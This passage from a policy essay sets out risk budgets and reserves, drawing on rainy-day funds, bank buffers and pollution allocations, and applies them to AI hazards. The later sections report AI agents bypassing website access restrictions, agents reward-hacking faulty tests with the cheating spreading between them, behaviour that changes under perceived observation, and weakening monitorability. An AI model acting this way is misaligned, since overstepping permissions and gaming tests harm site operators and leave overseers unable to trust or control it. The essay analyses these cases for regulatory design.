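- Wagner and Elder (2005), in *The Role of Budget Stabilization Funds in Smoothing Government Expenditures*, used data from 1969 to 1999. In most states spending did not become steadier over the business cycle, but it became about 20% less volatile in states that adopted a fund with binding rules.
- Stansel and Mitchell (2008) found that neither the existence of a fund nor its size had a significant link with stress in the 2001 recession, but that a strong withdrawal rule went with less stress.
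- Mitchell and Stansel later examined 1992 to 2009 and generally found that states with larger funds had less stress.
- Choi and Wu (2025), in *Impact of Stringent Budget Stabilization Fund Rules on US State Savings*, found that strict deposit rules increase the amount saved. The rules they studied include a high ceiling on the fund, required deposits from surpluses, and deposits that depend on swings in revenue.

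None of these studies could assign rules to states at random, and legislators who accept strict rules may be more careful with money anyway, which would make the rules look more effective than they are. Wagner also found that states hit harder by recessions were more likely to adopt a fund, so funds could be found mostly in states under stress and seem less useful than they are.

Wagner also compared each state's saving before and after it adopted a fund. Only one state began saving at a significantly higher rate, but more than a third held significantly larger balances because they kept their savings longer. States were more likely to benefit if they had explicit rules for deposits and withdrawals. This is encouraging for a risk reserve, because the regulator sets the room aside at the start and mainly has to stop people from using it.

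Savings held outside the official reserve may matter more than the reserve itself. In *Expenditure Smoothing under Balanced Budget Rules*, Bautista, Craig and colleagues found that states steady their spending mainly with cash held by agencies outside the general fund, and that rainy-day funds contribute only a little. Companies with risk allocations may have similar hidden savings. If A holds 40 units but needs only 36, it can absorb a 4-unit surprise of its own without asking anyone. But the regulator can't count on those 4 units for a hazard at B, because A is free to use them.

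### When nobody wants to draw

Strict withdrawal rules have a less consistent record than deposit rules, because they can stop states from using a fund at the right time. Eight states withdrew nothing from their rainy-day funds from 2008 to 2010, during the worst fall in revenue for decades. Delaware had a $750 million shortfall and $186 million in its fund, but it cut state employees' pay by 2.5% and raised its top income tax rate by a percentage point instead of using the money. As of 2017, it had never withdrawn money in the fund's 40-year history. A former Delaware official told The Pew Charitable Trusts that some people thought the fund was only for true emergencies, and the law didn't define what counted as one.

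Missouri's constitution required the state to repay any withdrawal from its reserve fund with interest over the next three years. If Missouri had drawn on the fund in 2009, it would have had to start repaying while revenue fell by another 5.1%. The state's former budget director said the repayment rule made the fund more suitable for a single catastrophe than for a long downturn. Rhode Island withdrew money in 2009, but then had to change its law to skip the repayment due in 2010.

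Fourteen states also required a supermajority vote for at least some withdrawals. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Why and How States Should Strengthen Their Rainy Day Funds* warns that this requirement can discourage legislators from even proposing to use the money.

Banks have shown the same reluctance. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses, and regulators require a minimum amount plus extra layers called buffers. Banks are supposed to build up buffers in good times and use them in bad times so they can keep lending. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) cites studies of the COVID-19 pandemic which found that lending grew more slowly at banks that were closer to using their buffers, even though supervisors had encouraged banks to use them.

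The committee suggests that banks may have been unsure of their future losses, worried about restrictions on dividends, or afraid that investors would see them as weak. It cautions that governments were supporting the economy at the same time, which makes the effect of the buffers hard to isolate. Weak banks would also be expected to lend somewhat less than strong ones. But the committee found similar behaviour in an earlier crisis, when US banks that fell below regulatory thresholds restricted their lending for a long time.

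Banks were more willing to use capital when regulators lowered the requirement. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found that these temporary reductions supported lending during the pandemic, although the evidence is weaker for the buffer designed to vary with the credit cycle. Using released capital carries less stigma than falling below a threshold because the regulator intended the bank to use it. A risk regulator could likewise reduce the stigma of a draw by announcing it as a decision about the whole budget instead of waiting for C to ask for help.

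People who are afraid to draw on a reserve may also hold a second one. In December 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* reported that UK banks held capital worth about 2% of their risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets, adjusted for riskiness) above all their requirements. One of several reasons it gave was a perception that banks could not readily use their buffers. In a risk budget, the equivalent would be companies leaving part of their allocations unused in case the regulator refused to release the reserve. The public would then also lose the benefits of the activity those unused allocations would have allowed.

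British regulators are now trying to make the buffers easier to use. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability in Focus on the bank capital framework* (2026) explains that they want to move towards a simpler system with a single releasable buffer. They also plan to lower the level of capital at which restrictions on payouts begin. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Statement on enhancing the usability and releasability of capital buffers* reiterates that buffers "exist to be used as necessary in a stress".

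The drawback of easier use is that a bank that keeps paying dividends has less capital left for the next shock. Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England announces plan to relax bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that some members of the Bank of England's own committee feared the wider package, which also softens another capital rule, might lead to more borrowing in financial markets.

Virginia legislators may withdraw up to half the balance of the state's rainy-day fund or half the shortfall, whichever is less. In the 100-unit example, under this rule, the reserve would cover 4 units of an 8-unit hazard and allocations would cover the other 4. After two such hazards, the reserve would hold 12 units instead of 4. If the first hazard were 30 units instead, half the balance would be the lower limit, so the reserve would supply 10 units and allocations 20.

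This kind of limit always leaves something for the next hazard, and because the companies cover half of each hazard from their own allocations, they have a reason to question doubtful claims. But even a 1-unit discovery would reopen the allocations, so a regulator might let the reserve cover small hazards in full. North Dakota has a stricter rule than Virginia. Since 2017 it has had to cut agency budgets before using its fund at all, according to the Volcker Alliance's *Rainy Day Fund Strategies*. That rule is a poor model for sudden hazards, because the main advantage of a reserve is that the companies don't have to make cuts immediately.

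### Where new room comes from

The cheapest way to refill a reserve is to fix the hazard that drew on it. The 100-unit budget counts risk per year, so the 8 units charged for C's tank return to the reserve once engineers have repaired the tank and an inspector has confirmed the repair. Each draw should have an end date, because otherwise C has little reason to pay for the repair and after a few years may treat the 8 units as part of its allocation.

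Wisconsin's rule on temporary transfers of pollution allowances prevents this. Under the Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Waste Load Allocated Water Quality Related Effluent Limitations* (2024), a temporary reallocation must last at least a year and ends when the discharger's permit does. Before the state approves it, everyone involved must give up any right to keep the allowance longer, and the state writes that waiver into the permit. A risk regulator could require the same waiver from C before drawing on the reserve. If C hadn't repaired the tank by the end date, the 8 units would move to C's own allocation.

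Retired allocations are another source. On Wisconsin's lower Fox River, the state may reallocate a discharger's share when its permit expires or when the discharger loses or surrenders it. The new division must include an explicit reserve. The Wisconsin Administrative Code sets out the steps:

1. The local planning agency publishes a notice that an allocation is available.
2. Anyone interested has six months to come forward.
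3. The agency holds a public meeting within 60 days of the end of that period.
4. It recommends a division that includes a reserve.
5. The state accepts or rejects the recommendation within six months.

The process can take 14 months, plus the time the agency needs to write its recommendation. That is slow, but companies that hope to expand can't claim the whole share before anyone has considered the reserve. However, the rule sets no minimum size for the reserve, so a token amount would satisfy it. The reserve is also for future growth, not for unknown hazards.

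Another part of the same Wisconsin rules shows how easily a growth reserve turns into an allocation. For towns on the lower Fox, the state calculated reserve capacity from expected population growth. At the rate used for one stretch of the river, 10,000 expected new residents would give the towns about 620 pounds a day of reserve capacity for oxygen-consuming waste. The formula adds this amount to the towns' starting shares and reduces the factories' shares in proportion. Nobody else can then use that capacity, even if the new residents never arrive.

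A risk regulator could hold a retired allocation in the reserve until it decides how to divide it. Suppose the reserve holds 12 units when C closes and C gives up all 15 of its units. The reserve rises to 27 during the public process. The regulator can then keep 8 of C's units to bring the reserve back to 20 and offer the other 7 to companies.

Verified risk reductions can also refill the reserve, but only if the allocation shrinks with the risk. Suppose A installs better equipment and its risk falls from 40 units to 36. If the regulator adds 4 units to a reserve of 12 but leaves A's allocation at 40, it has counted those 4 units twice. A newly found 16-unit hazard would seem to fit the reserve exactly, but if A then went back to using its full allocation, the total would be 80 + 8 + 16, or 104.

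The Department of Energy draws a similar distinction. If a contractor finishes a $100,000 task for $80,000, it can't move the remaining $20,000 into management reserve. But if it reduces the budget for the work by deciding to buy a component instead of making it, the difference goes back to the reserve. A low result in one year may be luck, and it doesn't commit anyone to spending less, as a smaller budget does.

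Taking all 4 units from A would discourage other companies from making improvements. The regulator could instead split them, cutting A's allocation to 38 and adding 2 units to the reserve. A could then sell its 2 spare units or use them to expand.

States can make refilling easier by saving more when money is plentiful. Virginia deposits half of any revenue growth above a six-year trend, and The Pew Charitable Trusts recommend this type of rule over fixed repayment dates. A risk regulator could similarly reserve a larger share of the room freed by plant closures and cheap new safety technology. But it can't rely on these gains alone, because hazards don't follow a business cycle and the next one may appear before any plant closes. A small fixed refill each year, plus a share of any unexpected gains, would be safer.

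Bank rules create pressure to refill in another way, by limiting payouts from a bank that uses its buffers. The rules were adopted after the crisis of 2007–09, when banks cut lending while continuing to pay dividends. The limits apply automatically, without an official's decision, so more of the bank's profit stays in the bank and rebuilds its capital. But regulators can also demand a refill too quickly. In the July 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, the regulators accept that banks may need several years to rebuild, on the grounds that a bank which has to refill its buffer quickly has less reason to use it at all.

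Refilling a reserve quickly doesn't keep it full. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Rainy Day Fund Growth Slowed in Fiscal 2024* (2025), every state that drew on its rainy day fund in fiscal 2020 had refilled it, at least temporarily, by the end of fiscal 2024. New Jersey replaced all $414 million it had withdrawn by the end of fiscal 2021, then emptied the fund again within a year. Its fund was empty at the end of fiscal 2025, when Wyoming's held enough for 320 days of spending (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026).

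### A four-year refill

Suppose the 8-unit hazard has reduced the reserve from 20 to 12, and 20 is still the right target, which a discovery can change. Nobody can repair the hazard soon. The regulator decides to recover 2 units from the three plants at the end of each year for four years:

| Year | Three allocations | First hazard | Reserve | Uncovered if a 15-unit hazard appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
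| 1 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 78 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 76 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 74 | 8 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 72 | 8 | 20 | 0 |

If the plants share the cut in proportion, A gives up 1 unit a year, B 0.625 and C 0.375. After four years they have 36, 22.5 and 13.5, the same as if the regulator had reopened allocations at the start. The reserve gives the plants those four years to find cheaper ways of reducing risk, but the public has less protection against another surprise in the meantime.

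If a 15-unit hazard appears in year two, the known risk becomes 78 + 8 + 15, or 101 units. The reserve covers 14 units of the new hazard, and the plants must give up the remaining unit immediately. That leaves the reserve empty, so a further hazard of any size would mean more cuts. Refilling it at 2 units a year would take ten years and reduce the three allocations to a total of 57 units. The regulator would have to choose between a faster schedule and spending more on repairs.

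Recovering 4 units a year for two years would have avoided the gap, because the reserve would have reached 16 by the start of year two. Whether the faster schedule is worthwhile depends on how likely another large hazard is. If a 15-unit hazard has a 10% chance of appearing each year, the slower schedule leaves a 19% chance that one appears while the reserve is too small to cover it. The faster schedule reduces this to 10%, but gives the plants half as long to make their cuts.

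A successful repair would also change the schedule. If engineers removed the first hazard early in year two, the reserve would rise from 14 to 22. The regulator could return 2 units to the plants and still have enough for a 15-unit hazard.

The regulator also needs a rule for new approvals in the meantime. A complete freeze would be simple, but it would shut out newcomers and do nothing to refill the reserve. A better rule would require anyone who wants a new or larger allocation to arrange for existing sources to retire more risk than it adds, with the excess going into the reserve. The requirement could depend on how far the reserve is below its target:

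units to retire = units requested × (1 + (20 − reserve) / 20)

Suppose a new plant, D, asks for 10 units in year two, when the reserve is at 14. The multiplier is 1.3, so D must pay the other plants to retire 13 units. D receives 10, and the other 3 raise the reserve to 17, enough to cover the 15-unit hazard. If the reserve were empty, D would have to pay for 20 units to be retired, and if it were full, only 10. Because the requirement changes gradually, there is no threshold that companies would try hard to stay above, as banks seem to do with their buffers.

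The same rule should apply when A, B or C wants to expand, or it would favour the companies that arrived first. Those companies could still block D by refusing to sell, though the yearly cuts would give them a reason to look for reductions. The regulator could also auction some of the recovered room once the reserve was full. A much safer newcomer would have an advantage. If D could replace a product of A's that creates 20 units of risk with one that creates only 10, it would retire more than the 13 units required.

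Inspectors must verify that the reductions are in place before D starts operating. If D opened on a promise of reductions, the total would rise at once and might never come back down. The regulator should also approve nothing while any known risk is not covered. After the 15-unit discovery in year two, D would have to wait until the other plants had removed the unit that was not covered.

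## How would the choice work for AI hazards?

AI developers have not set the total limits that a risk budget needs, so nobody can yet charge a new AI hazard to a real reserve. The steps for handling an AI hazard would be much the same as for a leaking storage tank. In the invented example below, a regulator can cover an 8-unit AI hazard from the reserve while engineers repair it. If the same hazard were 30 units, the developer would also have to keep a restriction in place. Estimating the hazard's size is the hardest step, because AI risk figures can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

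### Developers without a stated limit

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some criteria concern risk tolerance, the most risk a developer will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no condition an outsider could check.

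Most developers also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. An AI regulator would therefore lack both a total limit and a systematic search for the hazards that a reserve is meant to cover. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and a developer that matched the best score on each criterion would reach only 54%.

The scores measure written commitments, and a developer may do more or less in practice than its framework promises. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. But Stelling and colleagues' reasons for wanting a stated tolerance still apply. A developer without one decides how much risk is acceptable by choosing its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell when it has lowered its standards.

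### What CENTRY would measure

CENTRY, the system that Banerjee and Raju propose, would keep a running estimate of an AI system's risk. They define risk as expected harm, which is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up:

R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

Here ω is an outcome, L(ω) is how much harm it does and p(ω) is how likely it is. Nobody can observe R directly, so CENTRY estimates it from what the AI system receives and does. It repeats four steps:

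1. Compare the system's latest behaviour with a prediction and calculate the "surprise", which is the negative logarithm of the probability that CENTRY had given to that behaviour. Behaviour with a predicted probability of 1 in 100 scores 4.6, and behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores 9.2.
2. Infer how much the system's datasets, hardware and models could each explain the behaviour, and update a risk rating for each.
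3. Adjust the statistical model to fit the new evidence.
4. Predict the next interaction.

If a rating is too high, CENTRY intervenes, for instance by restricting a dataset or the computing power available to the system. The simplest test compares the total risk of the three components with their total budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that the budgets are 30 units for datasets, 20 for hardware and 50 for models, and the estimated risks are 25, 10 and 60. The total risk of 95 is within the total budget of 100, but the models are 10 units over their own budget. Banerjee and Raju therefore also define a stricter test that each component must pass separately.

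CENTRY has no reserve, but it might still detect a hazard that arises outside datasets, hardware and models, because unfamiliar behaviour would raise the surprise score. It would then divide the risk among those three components, since it has no other account. If one company's agents picked up a bad habit from another company's agents, CENTRY would probably raise the rating of the first company's model. A regulator could avoid this by adding an account for surprising behaviour that no component explains well, and charging the risk to a reserve until investigators find the cause.

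Banerjee and Raju recognise that their three-part sum is approximate. To guarantee that the true total is within the limit, the budget would have to cover any risk the sum leaves out. That would work like a margin of safety, but they don't set aside an amount for it.

CENTRY also includes proven limits on the expected length of a period of excess risk, calculated by adding the time to detect it and the time to correct it. Another result limits the excess risk that builds up during the correction, counting both its size and its duration, much as EASA's reaction table does for aircraft defects. These proofs assume that the interventions reduce risk reliably, which somebody would have to demonstrate for each AI system. Somebody would also have to supply the budgets and a scale for measuring harm, so developers or regulators would still have to decide how much risk is tolerable.

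### Three discoveries from 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its model Claude exceeded its permissions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

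Whether the October cases are a newly identified hazard depends on the date of the list. Anthropic had already reported more severe incidents on 30 July and 9 September. A list from June might have had entries only for people who misuse AI, in which case the July incidents would count as a new hazard and the reserve could cover them. By October the list should have had an entry for models that take unauthorised actions online. The October cases would then be evidence about the size of that entry, and a regulator should use them to correct the earlier charge instead of adding a new one.

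When Anthropic assessed the earlier incidents, it thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The cases in the October report are milder, but they occurred in internal use as well as in tests. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a developer can remove the whole hazard by changing how it runs tests.

Cheating that spreads between agents is harder to assign to either the reserve or an existing allocation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty. An agent could act honestly by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed the test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

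Agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

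A developer that tested this model alone would have missed most of the problem. The model still matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The instructions matter too, since 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The developer, the company that writes the instructions and the operator of the shared record could each reduce the hazard, so it needs its own entry in a risk budget. The reserve is the natural place to charge it until someone works out how much each party contributes.

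The experiments don't show how large that entry should be. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. Widespread cheating on a programming test is also far from a catastrophe.

These results are more informative about what to restrict first. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected. An operator should therefore keep rejected cheats out of the record as well as labelling them. Warnings from honest agents also helped: one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat, when 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

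*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI systems are weakening. This suggests the loss of a safeguard, as when the reservoir behind the Conowingo Dam filled with sediment. In a risk budget, the right response would be to recalculate every allocation that assumed the safeguard worked.

### A decision from start to finish

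Suppose the three sources in the 100-unit example are AI developers again, the reserve is at its original 20 units, and A finds that its AI agents sometimes work around access restrictions on real websites. All the numbers are invented.

A's staff search a year of records and find 250 workarounds, 100 in safety tests and 150 in employees' everyday use of the agents. A cuts off live internet access in the tests the same day, which removes the first 100. However, tests on a closed network may miss the behaviour that A is worried about. A more selective option is to block individual actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier, built by the company, that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

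An independent panel then checks a list of hazards dated before the discovery. The list covers misuse by outsiders and model theft, but not agents that exceed their permissions, so the panel classifies the hazard as new. If the list had covered such agents, A would have had to fit the risk within its own 40 units.

The panel next estimates the remaining risk from the 150 workarounds in everyday use:

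risk per year = workarounds per year × chance that each leads to a catastrophe

A's monitors may have missed up to half of the workarounds, so the true number is between 150 and 300. Engineers think each one has between a 1 in 5 million and a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a catastrophe.

- The low estimate is 150 / 5,000,000, or 3 units.
- The high estimate is 300 / 1,000,000, or 30 units.

The high estimate would bring the known risk to 110 units, which is over the limit. So until the panel knows more, A lets its employees' agents visit only approved websites. This prevents two-thirds of the remaining workarounds and reduces the range to 1–10 units. The regulator provisionally charges 10 units to the reserve.

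After 30 days of tests, the panel concludes that the monitors catch three quarters of workarounds, so there are 200 a year, and that each has a 1 in 2.5 million chance of causing a catastrophe. Without the restriction to approved websites, the risk is 8 units. A found the hazard through a deliberate search, and the regulator had expected such searches to uncover about 10 units. The regulator can therefore charge all 8 units to the reserve and leave the three allocations unchanged, which brings the known risk to 88 units and the reserve to 12. A should still keep the restriction if it is only a small burden. Otherwise, its employees can go back to using the whole web.

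The regulator also sets a repair date. Borrowing EASA's method, it lets a new hazard add at most a 4 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe before it is repaired. This hazard adds 8 in 100,000 a year, so A has six months to retrain the model.

Inspectors need a way to tell whether the retraining worked. Suppose the 200 workarounds occurred in 2 million sessions, or one in 10,000, and the regulator wants the rate to fall by 90%, to one in 100,000. If inspectors can detect every workaround and see none in N independent sessions, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N, so they would need 300,000 sessions to confirm that the target was met. If they could detect only three quarters of workarounds, they would need 400,000.

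The test sessions also have to resemble real use, because a model might behave differently if it thinks it is in a simulation. Anthropic tested this with one of its earlier incidents by editing the record to make it clearer that the situation was real. Its model Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Inspectors could use the same technique on A's model in a closed environment.

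If the repair succeeds, 0.8 units of risk remain. A fits these within its own 40 units, and the reserve returns to 20. If A misses the date, all 8 units move to A's allocation, leaving 32 for everything else it does. The total limit stays at 100 in either case.

### If the high estimate is right

Suppose the panel had instead concluded that the risk without the restriction was 30 units. A would then have to keep its agents on approved websites, which would leave 10 units to charge to the reserve.

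| Decision | Hazard of 8 units | Hazard of 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' agents | May use the whole web | Approved websites only |
| Charge to the reserve | 8 units | 10 units |
| Reserve left | 12 units | 10 units |
| Known risk | 88 units | 90 units |
| Time for repair | Six months | About five months |

The alternative would be to lift the restriction, empty the reserve and cut the allocations by another 10 units. Equal percentage cuts would take about 3 units from B and 2 from C so that A's employees could have open web access. Charging all 10 units to A would be fairer, but the reserve would still be empty for the next hazard. Keeping the restriction is better unless open web access is extremely valuable.

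A 30-unit hazard would also call for a larger reserve. The regulator chose 20 units because it expected several hidden hazards of about 5 units each, and a hazard six times that size would be strong evidence against this assumption. Before deciding how much to add, the regulator should ask B and C to search their records, because agents trained in similar ways may have the same fault.

### Are the probabilities good enough to add?

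Real estimates of AI risk are much less certain than this example suggests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. The study's examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses.

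A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, or 2,100 units. A single risk of that size would be 21 times the invented 100-unit limit. Adding 18 of them over five years gives at least 180%, which could be an expected number of catastrophes but not the chance of one. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

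The best reply is that a regulator can add uncertain figures if it uses their averages. If it thinks A's hazard is equally likely to be 3 or 30 units, it should count 16.5. Some comparisons also stay valid when every figure is wrong by the same factor. Suppose all the risks in the example are five times as large as estimated. The 8-unit hazard still makes up 9% of the known total, so the regulator can still compare the value of repairing it with that of other repairs. But the true total is 440 units, so a claim that it fits within 100 is badly wrong.

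A budget can therefore help a regulator set priorities for AI well before the regulator can show that the total risk is acceptable. A sensible first version would limit events that people can count, such as workarounds per million sessions. The regulator would then not have to estimate the chance that each workaround leads to catastrophe, which was the most uncertain number in the example and accounted for most of the gap between 3 and 30 units. But a simple count gives an unpaid fee the same weight as an attack on a power station, so the regulator would need separate limits for different levels of severity.

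### Would a reserve excuse known dangers?

A might leave its agents unrepaired because 8 units fit within the reserve, and spend its engineers' time on something else.

But a developer can also leave a danger unrepaired when there is no reserve, and then nobody records the extra risk. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some training and releases, but that "neither is stopping". Some known risk will continue while companies work on it. Charging it to a reserve at least requires someone to record its size and a date for removing it.

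This reply works only if the regulator can enforce the date. The states missed the Conowingo plan's first goal, which was due in 2025. If an AI regulator had equally little power over deadlines, a reserve would mostly give developers an excuse. The regulator would do better to require a restriction that stays in force until the developer finishes the repair.

### When one catastrophe is too many

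EASA's practice of spreading risk over an aircraft's lifetime is reasonable partly because investigators can learn from a crash and make later flights safer. Stelling and colleagues note that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn from them.

An annual average can also hide a very dangerous month. Suppose a developer runs a one-month experiment that creates risk at a rate of 1,200 units a year, then creates no risk for the other 11 months. Its average for the year is 100 units, but the rate during the experiment was 12 times that. A regulator can prevent this with a ceiling that applies at every moment, like the one EASA uses for aircraft with a known defect. It can also refuse to give developers credit for earlier safe months.

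A steady 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year adds up to a 4.9% chance over 50 years. If the catastrophe would permanently end civilisation, the 50-year figure matters more than the annual one, and a regulator could derive the annual limit from it. Keeping the chance over 50 years below 1% would require an annual limit of about 20 units, a fifth of the limit in the example.

Expected harm raises a similar problem, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths counts the same as 1,000 certain deaths. If a regulator set a single budget for expected harm, a developer could reduce a common but limited harm and use the freed allowance for a small chance of an irreversible one. Irreversible catastrophes therefore need their own limit, which developers shouldn't be able to raise by reducing other harms. None of these rules will satisfy someone who thinks no chance of such a catastrophe is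 tolerable. On that view, there is no acceptable risk to divide into allocations or a reserve, and the developer should stop.

### Hazards with a common cause

Vaid's results show how an estimate can go wrong when agents influence one another. Suppose a company has two agents write the same program and relies on at least one of them being honest. If each cheats 7% of the time and the company assumes they work independently, it will estimate that both cheat 0.5% of the time. But if the second agent can see the first one's accepted cheat and copies it 94% of the time, both cheat about 6.6% of the time, which is 13 times the estimate.

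Separate entries for shared causes can help only if they don't count the same harm twice. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers at 16.6%. Competition is dangerous largely because it may lead developers to release unsafe systems too soon, and other categories already include much of the harm from those systems. A budget would be clearer if it recalculated those risks with and without competitive pressure instead of adding another 16.6%.

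A regulator can also ask for better tests. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during evaluations. Developers could run each evaluation twice, once with the agents separated and once with them sharing a record, and the difference in results would be a first estimate of the risk from their interaction. But these tests can detect only the kinds of influence that someone thought to include.

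### No one keeps the whole account

Each developer's safety reports cover its own systems. For example, one of Anthropic's risk reports evaluates Anthropic's systems and focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". If six developers each decided that 30 units of risk was acceptable, the public would bear up to 180 units, and no one would have approved that total.

Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which makes this worse. Suppose ten developers each add 5 units of risk, and each argues that this is small compared with the risk from the others. All ten would be correct, but together they would add 50 units.

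A single developer could still start now by setting a limit for its own systems and holding part of it in reserve. If A limited itself to 40 units and kept 8 of them for its own unknown hazards, it could handle many discoveries without waiting for a law or for its competitors. A future regulator could also use its records. But A's reserve couldn't cover hazards that involve other companies' agents unless those companies shared their figures, and it wouldn't show whether 40 units was a fair share of what the public should bear. Solving both problems requires a body with the authority to set a common limit.

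### Risk in words

Developers often describe risk in words instead of numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one internal and one by METR, an independent evaluator. With this wording, a developer doesn't claim to distinguish between 3 units and 30 when nobody can, and reviewers can examine the argument without first agreeing on a probability.

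Verbal risk ratings can't be added together. Suppose "very low" means anything under 10 units. Two such hazards would fit within a reserve of 20, but three might not, and a regulator that judged each one separately would approve all three. The regulator could instead allow at most two unrepaired "very low" hazards at a time and require a restriction for anything rated higher. A third discovery would then force someone to repair or restrict one of the three. This rule is crude because it counts a 1-unit hazard the same as a 9-unit one, but it limits the total without precise estimates.

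Thresholds can also trigger action without a running total. Stelling and colleagues want developers to pair each measure of danger with a required level of protection, and to pause development or deployment if they can't reach it. Such a rule suits a single dangerous ability better than many small hazards, because each small hazard might stay below its own threshold. The rule also has to be binding, but most of the frameworks they examined use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like a pause.

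### When to halt deployment

A halt is the best choice when the highest plausible figure is far beyond the budget, because it doesn't require an accurate estimate. If A's hazard could have been as large as 300 units, and A had no way to restrict it, no use of the reserve would have kept the total within 100. A should then have stopped using the agents until the panel could rule out the high figures. A halt is also the best choice if a lost safeguard makes several allocations unreliable at once, or if the harm would be irreversible.

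Halting an AI system can also do harm, particularly when people use it for defence. After a US government order led Anthropic to suspend models in June 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted a warning that a blunt restriction can "hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams". A regulator should count such effects as risks. If halting A's agents removed 8 units of risk but added 10 by leaving hospitals and power companies more exposed to cyberattacks, the public would be worse off.

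These drawbacks are a reason to halt as little as possible. Anthropic's suspension of live web access affected its internal evaluations but not its customers' service. A narrow halt like that is also easier to reverse, as long as the developer and the regulator agree at the start on what would end it. For A's agents, that condition could be the 400,000 test sessions without a detected workaround.
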